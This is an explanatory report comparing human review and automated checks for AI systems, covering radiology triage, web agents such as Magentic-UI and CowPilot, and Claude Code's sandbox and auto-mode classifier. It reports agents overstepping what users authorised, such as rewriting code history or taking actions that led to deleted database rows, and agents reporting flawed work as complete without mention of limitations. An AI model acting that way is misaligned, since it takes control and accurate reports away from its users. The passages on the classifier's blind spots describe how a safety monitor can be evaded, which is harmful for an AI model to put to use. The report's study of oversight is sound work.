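A radiologist who reviews every scan spends most of the 48 hours on scans that the AI handles better. Dividing the scans between the radiologist and the AI gives 36 more correct answers in less than a third of the time, though the hard scans would probably take longer than average. The radiologist also reads the hard scans without knowing the AI's guess, so can't count the same evidence twice.

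Like the rule for handing a case to an expert, this only works if the AI's confidence is accurate, because nobody checks the cases where it is confidently wrong. Direct evidence for dividing the work is still thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

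### What experiments leave out

Doctors may object that they do more than answer test questions. They also examine patients, take responsibility, and sometimes recognise a disease the AI has rarely seen.

Missing context is a serious problem for the language-model trials. Goh and colleagues used cases in which clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts, and warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. In a later study that used real emergency records, the AI still made better diagnoses than doctors (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). But it worked from text alone, whereas a doctor can also see that a patient is struggling to breathe.

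Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made them more accurate. But radiologists with the history gained no more from the AI's predictions than those without it. Such context is therefore a good reason to send a doctor the cases where it matters, but a weaker reason to have a doctor review every AI prediction.

Doctors might be more careful when they are responsible for real patients. In the radiology experiment, however, a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays in hospital. A bonus cannot reproduce the fear of harming someone or being sued, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it, and usually measured short-term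 task performance rather than patient outcomes.

A patient may also want a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for it, and the law may require a person to be involved, whatever the average accuracy. MASAI shows that doctors can stay involved without giving every case the same amount of attention.

The objection is strongest for rare cases. Goh and colleagues excluded exceedingly rare diseases, and even MASAI recorded only about 175 interval cancers across both groups, too few to show how the sorting handles an unusual tumour. An AI that performs very well on average can still fail badly. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A reviewer can easily overlook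 an omission because there is no incorrect statement to notice.

Reviewing every case is a weak defence against such errors because of approval fatigue. A hospital could instead send a doctor the unfamiliar cases and a random sample of those the AI is confident about. In the example above, reading 2% of the 700 confident cases, or 14 scans, would take about 40 minutes. But if the AI makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 confident cases, a hospital that handles 1,000 X-rays a week would need to sample at this rate for well over a year to expect to see it once.

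## Web agents that stop for confirmation

An agent that books a trip in a web browser takes dozens of small actions, many of which depend on earlier ones. Its supervisor must judge the work and also decide when to check it, whereas a doctor reviewing a scan only judges one finished answer. If the supervisor checks only at the end, an early mistake may already have spoiled every later step, but checking every click saves little effort over booking the trip by hand.

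A web agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, uses a language model to interpret the page and choose an action, and then clicks, types or scrolls. Long tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, according to Zhou and colleagues. Most of the commercial agents they examined ran from start to finish. Some paused when they could not continue, for example because they lacked a password, but left the user to notice any other problems.

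### The controls in Magentic-UI

Microsoft researchers built a web agent that gives the user more chances to intervene. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source prototype in which a coordinating program passes steps to agents that browse, write code or handle files. The program treats the user as another member of this team. Someone booking a shuttle to work, for example, could intervene in five ways:

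- Before anything runs, the system asks about unclear points and writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan, perhaps to add the right booking site, and must accept it before the agent starts.
- While the agent works, the user can pause it, choose a different seat in the same browser window and hand back control. The agent can also ask for help, but its instructions tell it to try everything else first.
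- Before an action that may be irreversible, the user gets a permission prompt.
- The user can run several tasks at once, and a marker shows which of them need input.
- At the end, the user can go through the record of actions and screenshots or ask questions about the result.

The developers sorted actions into three groups according to whether they need approval. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. A click might open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a separate language model assesses each click and prompts the user only if it seems risky. This avoids many prompts, but the user isn't asked to approve a risky click that the model classifies as safe.

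Twelve people who tried Magentic-UI mostly wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Six of them thought the prompt for adding something to a shopping cart was unnecessary, which makes sense because emptying a cart takes seconds. Several wanted a third option, besides yes and no, to tell the agent what to do instead. Blind users of such agents also want to confirm consequential actions, as well as those they find hard to verify, according to *Are We There Yet?* (2026).

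Participants liked joint planning because they could add preferences the agent could not have inferred. Their main complaint was slowness. Many wanted to leave the agent running in the background, and one said watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Only five of the twelve said they would like to use the system frequently.

### Help from a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of user help on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and calculating. The agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Another language model played the user, commenting on the plan, answering requests for help and supplying a final answer if the agent had none.

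| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| Simulated user with a stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with GPT-4o and notes on each task | 51.9% | 10% |

In the last arrangement, the agent asked an average of only 1.1 times in the tasks where it asked at all. But the 10% leaves out much of what the simulated user did, so the improvement took more help than these figures suggest. The simulated user also helped with planning, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. The improvement over the agent alone was about 35 tasks, so if those 29 answers were right, they would account for most of the improvement.

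The notes were also unusually good, since they contained a person's written solution, often including the answer, though the researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because a real user can step in at any time. But this doesn't account for the notes, since a real user rarely has the solution written down.

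In their other tests, successful runs on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, took a median of 114 seconds and failed runs took 237 seconds, probably because a struggling agent tries one approach after another. A user could therefore check on runs that take much longer than usual, even if the agent asks no questions.

### CowPilot's five-second veto

In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension that puts the user on the loop. The agent highlights and explains its next action, then carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects. The user can take over for any number of steps and then hand back control. The agent gets a record of those steps so it doesn't repeat them.

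Three of the researchers played the user on 27 tasks from WebArena, a collection of working copies of shopping, social and technical websites.

| Who did the task | Tasks solved | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
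| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the person did 15.2% of the steps and took control an average of 0.73 times per task, usually because the agent was repeating an action that didn't work or had clicked something obviously wrong. The pair did better than either alone, unlike the average human-AI team in the meta-analysis described earlier. With Llama, a much smaller model, the person did almost half of the steps, and the pair still solved fewer tasks than a person alone.

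The lead of 95% over 89% amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and the users had designed the system themselves. Ou and colleagues also acknowledge that the order in which people used the two modes may have biased the comparison. The large gain over the agent alone is more convincing.

CowPilot measures human effort by the number of steps the person takes, which leaves out time spent watching the agent. A person with GPT-4o took 1.1 steps instead of 9.9 but also had to monitor 6.4 suggestions from the agent. At up to five seconds each, monitoring them adds as much as 32 seconds per task, plus the time the model needs to choose each action. The person cannot leave or supervise a second agent, so the fan-out is one. Ou and colleagues hope to identify the critical steps so that the person needs to watch only those.

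### Newer agents and their silent errors

Web agents have improved a lot since these tests. When OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36% (De Masi, *Terminal Is All You Need*, 2026). In December 2026, the three best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots (Artificial Analysis, *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, 2026).

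Longer and less tidy tasks are still harder for agents. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

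The large gains in the 2025 experiments therefore apply to weak agents. A person can raise an agent's success rate from 48% to 95%, but can add at most two percentage points for an agent that already scores 98%.

The errors that remain are also harder to notice. In the office tests, agents finished 400 attempts that lost points, and they reported 349 of them as done without mentioning any limitation. Most of the points were lost because agents misread values on the screen. Running the task again would not reliably expose these mistakes, because for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

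Magentic-UI's agents ask for help after they fail, but an agent that has misread a price does not detect the error, so it does not ask. The person then has to check the work without being prompted, and someone has to decide how often to check.

### How people check an agent's work

The eight people whom Zhou and colleagues watched using commercial agents did five tasks each, such as filling a grocery cart or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same pattern:

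1. Confirm: they compared the final screenshot with the result they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it looked wrong, they went through the record from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated everything from there on.

All 40 runs reached the first stage, 35 the second and 33 the third. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, because an agent could spend a long time building on a misunderstanding. Checking everything was no better, and one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

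There were some exceptions. Two people who knew the cooking game Overcooked well skipped straight to the key moments. In two of the invoice runs, participants downloaded the file and fixed small errors by hand. In five runs, people missed an error, sometimes because it was unclear what counted as one. For example, one agent chose a hotel that was slightly too expensive but had better transport connections.

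### A formula for placing checkpoints

Horvitz's rule for LookOut weighed a single decision. Zhou and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to a chain of steps, and look for the checkpoints that minimise the expected time until the whole task is right. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- Every result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, so they search for an error from the last point they checked.
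- One wrong step makes everything after it wrong.
- Once the user has approved a step, all earlier steps are right.

Suppose the user has approved everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The user takes time *c* to check the result there and, if it is right, continues from *j*.

If it is wrong, let *m* be the first wrong step. The user inspects steps *i* + 1 to *m*, which takes *d* per step, and spends *f* explaining the fix. The steps before *m* were right, so the agent resumes from *m* − 1 and repeats steps *m* to *j*, which takes *r* per step.

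Multiplying each case by its probability and adding them up gives the expected time:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*i*) is the expected time from step *i* to the end if every later checkpoint is in the best place, so it equals the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) over all *j*. *V* is zero after the last step. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, then *P*(no error) is *p*^(*j* − *i*) and *P*(first error at *m*) is *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*).

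This version uses the same times for every step, while the original lets them differ. The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to do each step the first time, because the checkpoints don't affect it. Zhou and colleagues also drop *f* when they search for the best schedule, because the user has to explain every error no matter when they find it.

### A four-step booking

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel, a taxi and a restaurant, and gets each right 90% of the time. Suppose also that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 30. The calculation works backwards from the end.

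With three bookings approved, the only possible checkpoint is after the fourth. The expected time is *V*(3) = 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 30 + *V*(3)). *V*(3) appears on both sides because the agent may make another mistake when it tries again. Solving for *V*(3) gives 15 seconds.

With two bookings approved, there are two choices:

- Checking after the third booking gives *T* = 10 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (5 + 30 + *T*), or 30 seconds.
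- Waiting until the end gives *T* = 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 60 + *T*) + 0.09 × (10 + 30 + 15), or about 24 seconds.

Waiting is therefore better. Working backward to the start in the same way shows that the user should check after the hotel and again at the end. The next table compares this schedule with two others, for agents of differing reliability.

| Chance that each step is right (illustrative) | Check every step | Check halfway and at the end | Check only at the end |
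|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 117 seconds | 126 seconds | 172 seconds |
| 90% | 60 seconds | 48 seconds | 53 seconds |
| 98% | 44 seconds | 25 seconds | 18 seconds |

If the agent gets each booking right 70% of the time, it gets all four right only 24% of the time, and checking each one prevents a lot of repeated work. If it gets each booking right 98% of the time, it gets all four right 92% of the time, so most intermediate checks find no errors.

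Zhou and colleagues found the same trend in a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps. When the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less, the fastest schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checkpoints fell rapidly, and at 99% a single check at the end was fastest, although seven of their eight participants disliked that practice.

Reliability can also vary within a task. When the researchers made four steps in the middle less reliable than the others, the best schedule put more checkpoints there. Slower confirmation spread the checkpoints out. A system could update its estimates, checking often at first on a new task and less often as the agent succeeds.

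The formula counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any step, so it would treat booking a non-refundable flight the same as adding an item to a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Magentic-UI does roughly this by requiring the user's approval for irreversible actions.

An agent can also check itself first. *SEAM* (2026) replayed an agent's bookings up to the last page before the click that would commit them, then asked the agent whether to submit or stop. This reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points and harmless ones by under 3. When the page showed the fact that made a booking harmful, harmful bookings fell by 17 to 27 points, but the agent still answered "stop" in fewer than half of the harmful cases. The check takes none of the user's time, so it is probably worth adding, but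 it lets through too many harmful bookings to replace a person.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people, using simulated agents whose speed and errors the researchers could control. Each person did a shopping task, an image-editing task and an Overcooked task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Participants saw a loading screen between checkpoints.

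The checkpoints reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%. The reduction was 17.4% in shopping, 7.5% in image editing and 15.6% in Overcooked. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checkpoints, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference. Most said the checkpoints did not disrupt their work. Some of those who had to check at the end felt lost because they did not know which step to inspect. Each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checkpoints, since there was less to review.

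Most of the 36 seconds saved was the agent's time. People spent an average of 22 seconds per task on diagnosis, so cutting this by 17% saved them only about four seconds, and they spent more time confirming. Nearly all the rest of the saving came from the agent repeating less work. Someone sitting in front of the screen still finishes sooner, but someone doing other work might prefer one longer check at the end to several interruptions.

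The average saving over all runs would probably be smaller than 13.54%, because that comparison left out the one error-free run that participants did. With the error rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and the extra checkpoints would only add time to those runs. However, under the model, the first error is more likely to come early than late, and checkpoints save the most time when it comes early.

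### Other ways to space the checks

The experiment compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, a baseline Zhou and colleagues chose because existing agents work that way. Beating it doesn't show that designers need a formula to schedule checks, since they could add a checkpoint every few steps instead.

The researchers compared their model's schedule with simpler ones, in which every step had the same probability of becoming a checkpoint. The probabilities ranged from about one checkpoint per task to one after every step, with 5,000 simulated runs for each. A lot of work had to be repeated when there were very few checkpoints, while confirming very many took a lot of time. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best of the simpler ones in all three tasks.

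This suggests that most of the benefit comes from having about the right number of checkpoints, and that their exact positions matter less, at least when all steps are similar. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, with the same times and error rates, so the simulations confirm that the schedule is good if the assumptions are right, but they cannot test those assumptions.

One of the assumptions is that the user always recognises a wrong result when they check it. If they don't, an extra checkpoint can do harm. If the user approves a wrong step and something later looks odd, they search only the steps after it and miss the cause.

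### Do people find the errors?

People who use Magentic-UI often miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the system's record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study drew on the same sessions as the interviews about Magentic-UI's controls. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and comparing an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result despite human supervision. In one, the agent's record listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

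The aquarium task went wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right total. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions and another was a written summary linked to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and any assumptions it had made. This time the agent had already finished, and participants judged whether its answer was right.

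| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Linked summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The displays were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People's explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong number from a page.

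Participants liked the list of assumptions because it showed choices they would not have thought to question. The agent might assume that a family does not live in Washington state, where residents get a discount at the aquarium. Users would find it tiresome to be asked about every such choice, but they can scan a list at the end in a few seconds.

### Faster and more confident

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers from an agent that used GPT-5, four with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

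| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

When participants recognised a wrong answer, they did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but their judgements were hardly more accurate. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary display.

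With only 12 participants, all of these effects are uncertain. The confidence interval for speed is consistent with no effect, and the interval for participants' confidence only just excludes it. Still, the increase in confidence is worrying, because someone who feels sure about a wrong answer has less reason to check it again.

The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong, so the display repeated the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. A separate program that checked each requirement against the website might do better, but it would also make errors.

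Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. De Masi argues that people can inspect an agent's work more easily when it consists of text commands, because the commands are both the actions and the record of them. With a web agent, the user has to compare a description with a picture of a page that may have changed since.

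The tasks were harder to check than most because the researchers preferred ones that nobody could verify from a single screenshot. Participants also knew that they were looking for errors and could spend about five minutes on each answer. Several said they would make less effort in everyday use.

These figures give a rough idea of when such a review is worth the time. With the new display, people took an average of 221 seconds (3.7 minutes) and recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%). For a review to save more time than it takes on average, the chance of an error multiplied by the time it would waste must exceed 3.7 / 0.54 = 6.8 minutes. If the agent is wrong one time in ten, an error has to waste more than 68 minutes to justify the review, and if it is wrong one time in fifty, nearly six hours. A review could easily be justified for a non-refundable flight booking, but not for a list of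 tuna recipes.

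## Permission prompts in the coding agent Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits a developer's files and runs commands on their computer. One mistaken command can delete a database or publish a password, so at first the agent asked permission before nearly every change. Answering a prompt takes only seconds, compared with the almost four minutes people needed to judge one finished answer from a web agent, but a coding agent can produce hundreds of prompts in a day. Anthropic has since given most of these decisions to a second AI model.

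### From asking about everything to exemptions

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked before changing a file or running any command except a few harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox, a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can change files in its working folder and connect to approved servers without asking. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to cross the boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut prompts by 84%. The sandbox restricts both files and network access because, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an agent with an open network connection could send out a secret key it had read, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox.

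A person sets a sandbox's boundary once, and it holds even when nobody is paying attention. The remaining prompts are also more likely to matter. But many tasks need something outside the sandbox, and someone has to configure each exception.

Many users got rid of prompts in riskier ways. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Of these rules, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever program the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

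OpenAI noticed the same habit among internal users of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of them allowed any command beginning with "python".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action went through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a remedy for uninformative prompts in which the system runs the command first, checks its effects and undoes them if they are unacceptable.

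A fair test of any replacement for manual approval therefore has to compare it with what people actually do, including the blanket exemptions they grant, because most users do not study every command.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. They probably do, but these two figures are weak evidence for it.

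If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users reject 30 in 1,000, so they must reject most of these for other reasons, such as a command seeming pointless. Their approval rate would be about 97% whether they caught every dangerous command or none.

Plans are also easier to disagree with than individual commands. When a user reviews a plan, the approach is still open, and changing it before the work starts takes little work. By the time a command appears, the user may already have accepted the plan it belongs to.

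Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (code changes submitted for approval) from AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. In the same projects, approval rates for humans' pull requests fell, and the agents' pull requests did not get smaller. The reviewers probably looked less closely, though some may have learned which changes they could trust.

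*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check.

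In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A tool that stopped asking about a command after twenty approvals could permanently exempt it just because the user was tired one afternoon.

### Interrupting instead of approving

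The February 2026 usage study found that experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve more but also interrupt more often. In Anthropic's analysis of why people interrupt, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Users aren't invited to give either kind of help when they are asked only for permission, so one interruption may improve the work more than many approvals.

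Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in about 35% of its stops and asked for approval of an action in only 11%.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns, the stretches of work between user messages, run without intervening. This isn't alarming in itself, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many need no correction. The longest turns are harder to supervise. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which exceeds the limit of about half an hour that Bainbridge set for effective monitoring.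 Anthropic concedes that supervising by interruption requires a user who is technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course, and that it works less well with several agents.

Anthropic concluded from the usage study that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but the evidence on habituation supports it.

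### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving each action and skipping all checks. Actions fall into three tiers, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes:

1. The agent may always read and search files, because this changes nothing. The user's own exemptions also apply here, except for very broad ones such as permission to run any Python program.
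2. The agent may edit files inside the project folder without a check. Developers normally keep a history of these files, so they can review and undo the edits.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to websites.

The classifier is a language model that evaluates an action in up to two stages. In the first, it outputs yes or no without any reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier processes the same information in a second stage, this time reasoning step by step.

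The first stage is quick and uses little compute, but it blocks too much. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions that the system missed, from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

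The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. It doesn't receive the results of commands either, because a web page or file could contain hidden instructions. But this means that if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

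The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders or turning off security logs. It also decides whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete versions of the code on a shared server. Like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, the classifier replaces a human overseer, but it follows written rules instead of imitating one person's decisions.

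When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually takes none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

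### A test with planted commands

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

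| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If the prompts had been kept as a second safeguard on every command, and people had paid the same level of attention, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

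People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the commands was random. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may account for part of the decline.

The testers were not working on their own code and had no data to lose. A developer would probably check a command aimed at their employer's database more carefully. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would stop only 54% of them.

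A bigger weakness is that Anthropic was studying its own product and used clearly dangerous commands, which should be the easiest for a classifier with a list of forbidden actions to recognise. The experiment also didn't measure how often the classifier blocked safe commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure from March suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, at least in the kind of work Anthropic's staff do.

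An experiment by Yan also found that people allowed many of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

### Why 17% missed and 89% caught are different measures

The classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in March and 11% of the planted commands in the later study. The two tests measure different abilities, so the lower rate doesn't show that the classifier improved.

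The planted commands were dangerous whatever the user had asked for. The 52 actions in the March test came from real sessions in which the agent overstepped its instructions while carrying out the user's task. Judging those actions also requires working out what the user agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

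The March sample is also small. The 17% miss rate reflects about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The March test also cannot show whether the classifier does better than people. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee had refused them or someone flagged them afterwards, so people had already caught some of them. Nobody knows how many similar actions went unnoticed. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

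### What one catch costs

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes 20 seconds, and the user catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, then the user answers 7,353 prompts (1,000 / 0.136) for every dangerous command they stop. This takes about 41 hours. The prompts are worth answering only if the damage from a dangerous command is, on average, worth more than 41 hours of the user's time. Counting the time the agent spends waiting would raise that threshold.

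The next table varies these assumptions. The fourth row assumes that a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, all of them for safe commands. The last row combines the classifier's 0.4% false-block rate with its 89% catch rate from the later study, and assumes that a person reviews each block and always judges correctly.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Prompts per 1,000 commands | Seconds per prompt | Dangerous commands caught | Attention per catch |
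|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 1,000 | 20 | 13.6% | 41 hours |
| Quick approval after 50 prompts | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 111 hours |
| Careful reading | 1,000 | 60 | 90% | 19 hours |
| Quick approval with a sandbox | 160 | 20 | 13.6% | 6.5 hours |
| Careful reading of the classifier's blocks | 5 | 60 | 89% | 5.5 minutes |

Careful reading takes three times as long as quick approval but finds almost seven times as many dangerous commands, so it takes less time per dangerous command found. However, few people would keep reading carefully for the nearly 17 hours that 1,000 prompts would take.

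Nearly one in five of the actions the classifier blocks is dangerous, so a person who reviewed only those would be much more likely to keep reading the prompts than if 999 in 1,000 were safe. In practice, auto mode requires even less attention, because a blocked agent usually finds another approach without asking anyone.

Twenty seconds per prompt may be too high for someone who clicks by reflex. At two seconds per prompt, a catch takes about four hours of attention. But each prompt still interrupts other work and leaves the agent idle until the person notices it.

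### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

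These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, serious harm occurred in 63 of them, and Anthropic's systems flagged all 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

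Users also chose their mode, and some kept manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is the better check.

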